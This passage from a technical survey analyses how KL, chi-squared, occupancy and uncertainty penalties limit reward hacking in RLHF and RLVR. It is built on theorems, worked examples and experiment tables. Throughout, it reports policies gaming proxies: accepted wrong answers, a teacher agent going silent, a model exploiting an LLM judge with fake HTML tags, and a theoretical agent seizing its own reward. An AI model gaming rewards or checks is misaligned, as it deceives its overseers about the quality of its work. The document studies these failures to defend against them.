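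Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's text, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1 percent of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model, which is far less reward per nat than in the heavy-tailed examples.

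These tests measured the reward rather than its error. A light-tailed reward suggests that the error is also light-tailed but doesn't prove it, because a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed true reward could in principle cancel. Kwa and colleagues could search only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and they expect that future sources of reward may have heavier tails. A reward model with a limited context can take only finitely many texts as input, so its rewards are bounded and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. In practice, what matters is whether they look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

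More recent evidence is limited. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that scores from common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on prompts like those the models were trained on. They therefore had to make the tails heavier artificially for one set of experiments. In another set, they attacked the reward model with chosen tokens, and the model's own weaknesses produced the heavy tails. Ordinary samples can thus look harmless even if an optimizer could find inputs with extreme scores.

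### A reference that imitates people

A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy. In RLHF that policy is a model trained to predict text, so it only approximates the people whose behaviour one might trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to the reference policy and still do things that the imitated people never would.

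This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy a triangle inequality, so two policies can both be close to a third in KL but infinitely far from each other. In the three-action example, suppose the people give the plain answer 60 percent of the time, give the good answer 40 percent of the time, and never give the exploit answer. The imitator, which is the reference policy, gives the exploit answer with probability 0.001. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. The optimized policy at τ = 2 is 0.044 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the people is infinite. If the people were the reference, the optimized policy would not give the exploit answer at any τ.

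Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator has this weakness. Their imitator uses Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that averages the predictions of all computable models, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. It assigns some probability to simple behaviour in new situations because past data have not ruled that behaviour out.

For any model of the people being imitated and any simple event that has never happened, there is a second model that agrees with the first until the event occurs and then switches to a policy with nearly maximal reward. If the switch adds 20 bits to the program, the second model starts with 2^(−20) times the weight of the first. Past data cannot change this ratio, because the two models have made identical predictions so far. After the event, the reward-maximizing policy therefore makes up at least about 2^(−20) of the imitator's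 prediction. An agent that waits for the event and then follows that policy incurs a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9 nats over its lifetime.

The agent incurs the KL penalty only once, at the switch, however long it continues afterwards. More training data helps by raising this penalty, because the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that their complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The argument that this is dangerous also assumes that nearly maximal reward leads to bad behaviour, as it would if the agent could seize control of its own reward.

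No one can run Solomonoff induction, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation, with Mixtral-8x7B playing the student and also serving as the reference policy. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as rated by another model. They capped the total KL divergence over the episode at 10 or 20 nats.

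The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher often got an empty reply from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reliable reward of 0.5. The agent with a KL budget of 20 nats used much of it early to establish this pattern, after which staying silent added very little divergence. The agent with 10 nats did the same less consistently. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agents were silent at least as often, even though their average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should monitor the total divergence instead of the average per token.

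If a policy always does something that the reference does with probability w, its KL divergence from the reference is at least log(1/w). A budget of 10 nats therefore lets the agent always do something only if Mixtral does it with a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt, without having measured it in the training data, that teachers in real conversations are repeatedly silent that often, so the agent is probably further from real people than from Mixtral, which imitates them.

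GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unoptimized model to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85 percent. The experiment included only seven training runs, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one because the agent had learned too little. They also say that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. The theorem would require silence to be simple because it earned a high reward, but although silence was simple and did earn a high reward, the reward was not what made it simple.

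A proposed remedy is to use a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. It considers every plausible model of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns. It uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help. For example, if the two plausible models are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.399, 0.001), the imitator's action probabilities are (0.6, 0.399, 0), and it asks for help with probability 0.001. As long as the correct model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do, so a KL limit relative to the imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people. There is no practical way yet to compute such an imitator for a language model, and if the plausible models disagree too much, it mostly asks for help.

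### A penalty without information about correctness

A KL penalty depends only on the policy and the reference, so another problem remains even when the reference is a perfect copy of the intended one. Moya, Thornley and Lin (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026) study this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. For example, a check might run code against a few tests and accept a program that would fail on other inputs. They assume that the check accepts every correct answer, and they call an accepted wrong answer a hack.

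Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 20 percent of the time, hacks 30 percent, and rejected answers 50 percent. Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio at 2 to 3 for every value of τ. At τ = 0.5, correct answers rise to 35 percent and hacks to 53 percent.

Training without the penalty can be worse. With one parameter for each kind of answer, Moya and colleagues show that the log-odds of hacks relative to correct answers change at the rate

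(1 − p)(p_H − p_G),

where p_G is the probability of a correct answer, p_H that of a hack, and p their sum. Hacks are more common at the start, so their lead keeps growing. If the equations run to the end, the policy hacks every time, although a correct answer would earn the same reward. A KL penalty prevents this by pulling the ratio back towards the reference's.

In a neural network, which shares parameters between answers, two effects determine whether hacks make up a growing share of accepted answers. First, hacks contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are. Second, an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour hacks even more, or it may favour them less and slow their growth.

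The KL penalty can also undo progress. Suppose a policy has learned to answer correctly 90 percent of the time and hack 10 percent of the time, while the reference answers correctly 60 percent of the time and hacks 40 percent. The check accepts both correct answers and hacks, so the two policies earn the same reward. The KL penalty then moves the policy back to the reference, which lowers its rate of correct answers to 60 percent and raises its rate of hacking from 10 to 40 percent.

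Moya and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the check's verdicts and other records of training can guarantee, for every division of the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks, that hacks become rarer and correct answers do not. Swapping the two labels leaves the training records unchanged, so the method makes the same updates. An update that makes hacks rarer under the original labels therefore makes correct answers rarer under the swapped ones. This result applies to a KL penalty if its reference is the same in both cases.

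The theorem covers every division compatible with the check's results, including absurd ones. Knowledge about the task can exclude many of these, and a penalty may work well on a particular problem. The standard is also strict, because it requires hacks to become rarer at every moment of training. A policy whose hack rate stayed at one in a million answers would fail it, though most users would be satisfied with that rate.

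A KL penalty can still guarantee that hacking remains rare if it was rare in the reference. Let h be the probability of a hack under the reference. Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to show that a policy at divergence K hacks with probability at most h + √(K/2). For small h this is very loose. Merging all hacks into one event and everything else into another can't increase the divergence, so the exact limit is the largest x that satisfies

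x log(x/h) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − h)) ≤ K.

Solving this gives:

| Hack probability under the reference | Limit at 0.02 nats | Limit at 0.2 nats | Limit at 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.29% | 2.2% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 39% |
| 20% | 28% | 48% | 100% |

Moya and colleagues prove that if a policy starts at the reference and follows the exact gradient of the penalized objective, its KL divergence from the reference, K, never exceeds (1 − p)/τ, where p is the initial acceptance rate and τ is the penalty coefficient. If the check initially accepts half of the answers, τ = 1 limits K to 0.5 nats. If the reference hacks 0.1 percent of the time, the policy can then hack at most 13 percent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1.2 percent requires τ = 25, which would leave the policy little room to learn.

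Harm depends on how bad each hack is as well as how often the policy hacks, so limiting the frequency alone does not limit the harm. The guarantee also requires knowing how often the reference policy hacks, which the check itself cannot measure. If people inspect 3,000 randomly chosen answers from the reference policy and find no hacks, they can be about 95 percent confident that its hacking rate is below 0.1 percent.

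Moya and colleagues use inspections during training as well. Their method estimates which change in the parameters would make the policy less likely to produce the hacks already found. It then removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, so every reduction in hacks becomes an equal increase in correct answers. They prove that hacks become rarer and correct answers more common if the inspections cover all the hacks the policy produces and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the reward. Partial coverage can also work if the correction based on the hacks people find is in roughly the right direction for the ones they miss.

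## Other divergences and other places to put the penalty

A KL penalty on actions can be too weak because it can stay small even when the policy makes a rare, badly overrated action much more common. It can also be too weak to prevent small changes in behaviour that add up over many steps. Researchers have responded by changing the divergence, by penalizing changes in the states the policy visits as well as in its actions, and by lowering the reward model's estimates where they are uncertain.

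### A bound that needs only the variance

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in each action's probability:

χ²(π‖π0) = Σₐ π0(a) (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)².

Let m be the average error under the reference policy. The relative changes average to zero under π0, so we can subtract m from Δ without changing the result:

expected error under π − m = Σₐ π0(a) (π(a)/π0(a) − 1)(Δ(a) − m).

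The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Therefore

expected error under π ≤ m + √(χ²(π‖π0) × variance of Δ under π0).

In the three-action example, the error has mean 0.01 and variance 0.10 under the reference. The KL-penalized policy at τ = 2 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.136, so its expected error is at most 0.127. Since its proxy reward is 1.57, its true reward is at least 1.44. The KL bound guarantees a true reward of 1.20 with the multiplier set to 2 and 1.36 with the best multiplier. The policy's true reward is 1.47.

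The chi-squared bound requires a finite variance, whereas the KL bound requires large errors to be exponentially rare. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1. The KL bound is infinite, but the variance is 0.75, and a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 0.04 has an expected error of at most 1.67. If the probability is 1/x² instead, the variance is infinite and the chi-squared bound fails too. Even then, the extreme policies described in the previous section have large chi-squared divergences, about 100 and 10,000, although their KL divergences were only 0.0105 and 0.0017.

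### Linear instead of exponential weights

To see which policy a chi-squared penalty produces, subtract ½τχ² from the expected reward. For small departures from the reference, this nearly equals the KL penalty with the same τ. Writing w(a) for π(a)/π0(a), the objective is

Σₐ π0(a) [w(a) r(a) − ½τ (w(a) − 1)²].

At the optimum, r(a) − τ(w(a) − 1) must be the same for every action the policy uses, because otherwise moving probability between two of them would help. This gives

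π(a) = π0(a) × (1 + (r(a) − r̄)/τ),

where r̄ is the average reward under the reference. If this makes some probabilities negative, the policy drops those actions and r̄ gives way to a threshold that makes the rest sum to 1. With a uniform reference, this is the sparsemax policy.

An action's weight now grows linearly with its reward, which changes the running example considerably:

| Penalty weight τ | π(exploit), KL | True reward, KL | π(exploit), chi-squared | True reward, chi-squared |
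|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 1.47 | 0.003 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 1.19 | 0.006 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.861 | −3.19 | 0.010 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 1.000 | −4.00 | 0.018 | 1.89 |
| 0.05 | 1.000 | −4.00 | 0.082 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | −4.00 | 0.402 | −0.41 |

The true reward peaks at 1.93 near τ = 0.40, compared with 1.47 under KL. It falls below the reference policy's true reward only when τ is under about 0.04, compared with 1.24 under KL. As τ decreases, the policy can move from *plain* to *good* long before *exploit* becomes common.

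The same caution loses reward when the proxy is right. If the true reward for exploit were 6, the chi-squared policy at τ = 0.5 would earn 1.93 and the KL policy 5.42. Like the KL penalty, the chi-squared penalty can't distinguish a correct answer from a hack with the same score.

### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence for offline alignment, where the learner has a fixed set of n comparisons between pairs of answers sampled from the reference model. The learner's reward estimate may be badly wrong for answers that rarely appear in the data.

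Huang and colleagues modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under a KL penalty, the reward equals τ log(π/π0) plus a constant for each prompt, so DPO substitutes this expression for the reward and fits the policy directly. Their method instead substitutes τ(π/π0 + log(π/π0)), where the first term comes from a chi-squared penalty and the logarithm from a KL penalty. They need the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set probabilities to zero, where the substitution fails, but any positive weight on the logarithm gives the same guarantee.

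If true rewards lie between 0 and R, an answer's probability can grow by a factor of at most about 1 + R/τ under the mixed penalty, and by up to about exp(R/τ) under KL. For R = 1 and τ = 0.05, these factors are about 21 and 485 million.

The guarantee compares the learned policy with any other policy. Up to constants, the shortfall in true reward is at most

V e^(2R) √(C log(N/δ)/n).

Here N is the number of candidate policies, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and V is an upper bound on the reward differences that the candidates imply. C equals 1 plus the comparison policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference, and measures how poorly the data cover that policy. In the three-action example, C is 2.5 for the policy that always chooses good and 1,000 for the policy that always chooses exploit.

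This result requires the candidates to include the optimum of the mixed-penalty objective and the comparisons to follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one answer depend exponentially on the difference in reward. The best τ depends on C. If C is unknown, a guarantee is still possible, but with C in place of √C. The factor e^(2R) is 7.4 for R = 1 and about 22,000 for R = 5.

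The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the candidate policy that the data cover worst. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a safe answer worth ½, which the reference gives half the time, and two rare answers with probability 1/(2n) each. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. All remaining answers are worth 0. For n = 100, the data have a 13 percent chance of containing neither rare answer, and the learner may then guess wrong.

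After a wrong guess, a weak KL penalty puts too much probability on the worthless rare answer, while a strong one keeps the policy close to the reference, which gives worthless answers about half the time. The best KL weight yields a true reward of 0.42 and the best mixed penalty yields 0.48, compared with 0.50 for always giving the safe answer. In a more elaborate construction in the paper, no KL weight works well.

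*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) cites a newer result that may narrow the contrast, a 2025 proof that on the order of 1/ε samples suffice offline when the data cover a single policy. The guarantee appears to apply to the penalized objective, which is an easier target than true reward.

Huang and colleagues also trained a model with one billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. At τ = 0.05, their method won 56.5 percent of comparisons after one pass through the data and DPO won 55.8 percent, a difference within the noise. After four passes, their method won 48.0 percent and DPO won 38.0 percent. At τ = 0.005, their method won 50.6 percent after one pass and DPO won 14.7 percent. Their method is therefore much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but comparing the two at the same τ favors it because it penalizes more strongly.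 With the best settings for each, the two methods were about equal.

The theory covers errors from having too few comparisons, but not mistaken preferences. The guarantee also does not extend to preferences that can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. Huang and colleagues prove that, for such preferences, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal result from good coverage of the target policy alone, however much data it has.

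### Why small changes in action can matter

Over many steps, a small change in each action can lead to very different states. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a controller that doses insulin for patients with type 1 diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the action probabilities, but over time it moves glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

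One of their proofs uses a simple version of this problem. An agent starts in a good state, worth 1 per step, and can move to a bad state, worth −1, from which it never returns. The proxy swaps these two rewards but agrees with the true reward elsewhere, so the proxy and true rewards are positively correlated overall. With γ = 0.99, suppose the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 0.01 per step and another policy leaves it with probability 0.02.

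The KL divergence is only 0.004 nats per decision in the good state, and its discounted sum is 0.13, but the bad state's share of the occupancy measure rises from 50 to 66 percent. The proxy return rises by 33 and the true return falls by 33. A KL penalty on actions would need a τ of about 250 to cancel the gain in proxy return, because the penalty is zero once the agent has reached the bad state. An occupancy penalty applies to every step spent there.

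Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this failure can occur with any f-divergence between action distributions, including KL and chi-squared. For each such penalty, they construct a problem in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized proxy but does worse than it under the true reward. They choose the horizon after fixing the penalty, so a weight chosen to suit a known horizon might still avoid the failure.

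### A penalty on the occupancy measure

In their alternative, a proxy is acceptable if it has a positive correlation ρ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the reference. Under this definition, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong where the reference never goes, and a policy isn't reward hacking merely because it falls short of the optimum.

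Let G and G̃ be the gains in true and proxy return over the reference, with returns scaled by 1 − γ, and let σ and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [G̃/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²(μ_π‖μ_π0))],

where the divergence now compares occupancy measures. To prove it, they scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, and subtract ρ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ², and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how much the policy can gain from it.

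Maximizing the right-hand side amounts to maximizing the proxy return minus σ̃√(1 − ρ²) times the square root of the divergence. The bound is zero for the reference policy, so the policy that maximizes it can't do worse than the reference under the true reward, but it might not do better. For every ρ between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

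In the three-action example, ρ is 0.81 and the recommended weight is 0.30. The resulting policy chooses good 97.9 percent of the time and exploit 2.1 percent, and it never chooses plain. The theorem guarantees a true reward of at least 1.74, and the policy gets 1.88.

In larger problems, the occupancy measure cannot be computed directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. They use its output, which estimates the log of the ratio between the two occupancy measures, to adjust the reward. They alternate between updating the discriminator and the policy.

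They tested the method in five settings. In the traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and without a penalty the automated cars learned to block an on-ramp so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In the language-model test, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The table gives median true rewards over five runs:

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on state–action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
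|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Moving the penalty from actions to occupancy mattered more than changing the divergence. In the four settings other than the language model, chi-squared on actions did about as well as KL on actions, and for glucose control KL on occupancy reached −48.9, close to the best result. The grid was an exception, where chi-squared on occupancy scored 9.17 and KL on occupancy scored 6.86. These results use the best penalty weight for each method, chosen by true reward, which a designer normally couldn't measure. However, the occupancy penalties performed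 well over a wider range of weights than the action penalties.

The language-model row has only one kind of chi-squared penalty because the divergence between action distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures in that setting. A whole answer counts as a single action, and the prompt doesn't depend on the policy. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

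### Spreading visits across states

*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren et al., 2025) studies a bonus for the entropy of the states a policy visits. The bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform distribution over states. It rewards using several routes, whereas policy entropy mostly adds randomness along one route.

For example, suppose two corridors of 20 states each lead to the same goal, and the agent chooses between them only at the entrance. Using both equally raises the policy entropy by log 2 at that one decision, which averages about 0.035 per step. It raises the entropy of the state distribution by log 2 ≈ 0.69, so a state-entropy bonus with the same weight gives a much stronger incentive to keep using both.

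The bonus also has a robust set. Let Δ(s) be the amount by which an adversary lowers the policy's average reward in state s, S the number of states and ε the adversary's budget. The set contains the changes for which

(1/S) Σ_s exp(Δ(s)/τ) ≤ exp(ε/τ).

When τ is close to zero, the adversary can't lower the reward in any state by more than ε. As τ grows, the condition approaches a limit on only the average reduction across states, so the adversary can concentrate the reduction in a few of them. With 100 states and ε = 0.1, the reward in a single state could fall by up to 10. The worst case lowers the reward most in the states that the policy visits most, while the worst case for policy entropy depends only on the action probabilities within each state.

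Ashlag and colleagues found a matching pattern in a grid world. State entropy helped most when a large wall blocked part of the grid or the goal moved, and policy entropy was slightly better against small scattered obstacles. State entropy also helped a simulated arm push a puck around a new wall. The agents with the state-entropy bonus also had some policy entropy for stability, so the tests measure the effect of adding state entropy to policy entropy.

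The state-entropy bonus is harder to estimate than policy entropy. In D dimensions, the error of the usual estimator shrinks like n^(−1/D) with n sampled trajectories, compared with n^(−1/2) for policy entropy. With D = 6, halving the error takes 64 times as many trajectories, compared with 4 times as many for policy entropy. With only four trajectories per estimate, the state-entropy bonus no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. When estimated from a single trajectory, the bonus can even reward the wrong behaviour, because a long, deterministic detour visits many states.

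The lack of a reference is a serious weakness when the reward is misspecified. If the proxy reward overrates a harmful state, a state-entropy bonus steers the agent away from it only by encouraging visits to other states too. The grid-world tests moved the goal or blocked the way to it, and broad coverage helps with both changes.

### Lowering rewards that are uncertain

All of these penalties ignore how confident the reward model is. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score for each answer with a probability distribution over scores. An adversary can shift that distribution towards low scores but pays b times the KL divergence from the original. The worst case gives the effective reward

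r̃ = −b log E[exp(−r/b)].

If the score is normally distributed with mean m and variance s², the effective reward r̃ is m − s²/(2b). The policy then maximizes r̃ with the usual KL penalty. Uncertainty about a score therefore lowers the effective reward, whereas it raised it in the earlier Bayesian calculation.

Suppose eight of ten reward models score exploit at 6 and the other two score it at −4. The average is 4, but the effective reward is 1.30 at b = 4, −0.83 at b = 2 and −2.39 at b = 1. Training the running example on −2.39 with τ = 1 raises the true reward from 1.19 to 1.64, but training on the average of 4 already raises it to 1.58.

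The formula connects three existing rules for combining reward models. A very large b gives the average score, b near zero gives the lowest score, and the normal approximation gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. That approximation can be too pessimistic. In this example, at b = 0.5, it gives exploit a score of about −12, far below the score from any of the reward models.

Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the policy's KL weight for simplicity, though the two control different things. Tying them together makes the reward less pessimistic as the policy penalty grows. Their argument is theoretical and depends on a distribution that reflects the model's real uncertainty. With five reward models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of 71 percent. If all ten models score exploit at 6, the adjustment leaves the effective reward at 6 for every b.

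### What each method needs to know

| Penalty | Information the protection depends on | Main difficulty in practice |
|---|---|---|
| KL on actions | How often the reference makes large errors, weighted exponentially | Rare errors dominate the bound |
| Chi-squared on actions | Mean and variance of the error under the reference | A few large probability ratios dominate the estimate |
| Mixed penalty (Huang and colleagues) | Suitable candidate policies, bounded rewards, and coverage of a good policy | Choosing τ without knowing the coverage |
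| Chi-squared on occupancy (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Correlation of the two rewards under the reference | Training a discriminator alongside the policy |
| State entropy (Ashlag and colleagues) | Which parts of the state should vary | Many trajectories per estimate |
| Reward uncertainty (Hahami and colleagues) | A calibrated distribution over scores | Several reward models that don't share the same errors |

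Chi-squared is also hard to use on long answers, because one plus the divergence multiplies across tokens, whereas KL divergence adds. If each of 500 tokens independently contributes a chi-squared divergence of 0.01, the whole answer has a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats but a chi-squared divergence of 1.01⁵⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 144.

None of these methods can make up for missing evidence. As in the previous section, a reviewer who reads 1,000 reference answers may see no exploit. The proxy and the true reward then agree perfectly in the sample, so the estimated correlation is 1 and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula sets the penalty to zero. The clean sample does give about 95 percent confidence that errors occur in less than 0.3 percent of answers. If the reviewer also knows from another source that no answer is overrated by more than 10 points, then at that confidence level the variance of the error is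 at most 0.30, and the chi-squared bound guarantees the τ = 2 policy a true reward of 1.33, compared with 1.26 from the best KL bound.

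## Experiments on KL penalties and reward hacking

Most of the calculations so far describe exact optima. A real training run takes small steps on a network whose parameters affect every answer at once, and it usually ends before reaching an optimum. Experiments can show what a KL penalty does under those conditions, but they have to distinguish a penalty that improves the result from one that only slows reward hacking. Limiting how far the policy moves can keep a run from over-optimizing the misspecified reward, but so can ending the run earlier. The penalty improves on early stopping only if it produces a policy with a higher true reward than any policy the unpenalized run passes through.

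### Gold and proxy reward models

Measuring true reward throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 percent of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked the language model's score under the gold model.

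They did this in two ways, with best-of-n sampling and with PPO. In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: d(a − b d)

PPO: d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at e times that distance. The KL divergence is d², so the run has lost all its gain once the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n the factor is 4. The PPO formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

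Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

If the errors in the proxy reward were independent and normally distributed, the gold reward would have kept rising. Because it fell, Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors have a different form or that some other effect is at work.

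### A penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their PPO runs. In a separate test, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty's weight. The penalized runs settled at a smaller divergence, but their gold reward at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty, so the penalty did not raise the best gold reward attainable in this test.

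The KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold rewards. The exact theory predicts the rise in proxy reward, since the penalized optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy with the same divergence. The theory gives no such guarantee for the true reward. In the three-action example, the penalized optimum at τ = 1 has a divergence of 0.39 nats, a proxy reward of 2.00 and a true reward of 1.19. A policy with the same divergence that only moves probability from plain to good has a proxy reward of 1.83 and a true reward of 1.82.

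Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be particularly sensitive to training settings. Their runs without a KL penalty were still regularized, because PPO limits how far each update moves from a recent policy. This limit slowed the growth of the divergence from the initial policy and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also caution against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. PPO needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a policy can change in ways that raise the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward. At equal proxy scores the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

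*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later confirmed the shape of the curve for DPO and similar methods. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward, and the PPO formula fit them with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate, but did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect. Earlier research therefore gives little guidance on how much divergence a particular dataset can support.

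### Comparisons with gradient regularization

The KL penalty helped more in newer experiments than in Gao and colleagues' test, at least when the reward was easy to exploit. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compares training with a KL penalty to training without one and to a method that avoids sharp peaks in the proxy reward.

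A policy sits on a sharp peak if a small change in its parameters would lower its proxy reward a lot. If similar answers deserve similar true rewards, a sharp peak suggests that the proxy is wrong there. Gradient regularization therefore subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the gradient of the expected proxy reward from the objective. This requires computing a second gradient at slightly shifted parameters. In one experiment, the extra computation raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

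The table compares the methods on Qwen 2.5 models. AlpacaFarm is a set of general instructions, scored here by how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, scored by accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Task, reward and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
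| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model, 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, rule-based check, 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge, 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge, 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

On AlpacaFarm, Ackermann and colleagues stopped every run early according to its win rate in training, including the runs without a penalty. Runs with the KL penalty still did better by 4 to 9 points, so the penalty seems to have done more than early stopping could. This evidence is limited because they searched over several strengths for each penalty, which gave the penalized method more attempts, and because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results.

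On GSM8K, the effect of the KL penalty depended on the reward. When the reward was a rule that checked the final answer, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the reward came from a small language model acting as judge, the unpenalized policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on the test problems peaked early and then fell, to 1.9 percent for the larger model. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, though stopping the run at the peak would also have prevented part of it.

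Ackermann and colleagues tested whether repeatedly resetting the reference to the current policy works like weakening a fixed penalty, as the exact theory predicts. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. For Pythia 1B, resets raised the win rate from 62 to 78 percent, and no fixed penalty weight they tried reached the same gold score. For the larger of two Qwen models, resets made no difference.

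The two methods share an optimum but reach different policies in practice, so the resulting policy depends on the path of training. After each reset, the proxy reward rose quickly and then levelled off. The gradient shrank only after that, and as it shrank, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own answers. Ackermann and colleagues conclude that resets are an indirect form of gradient regularization.

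Their theory assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which does not hold for text. They also acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region where the proxy is consistently wrong. In a small decision problem with a flawed automatic check, Moya and colleagues found that hacks became more common under gradient regularization. The check gave hacks and correct answers the same reward, so hacks did not have to be sharp peaks in the reward.

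### Automatic checks that accept wrong answers

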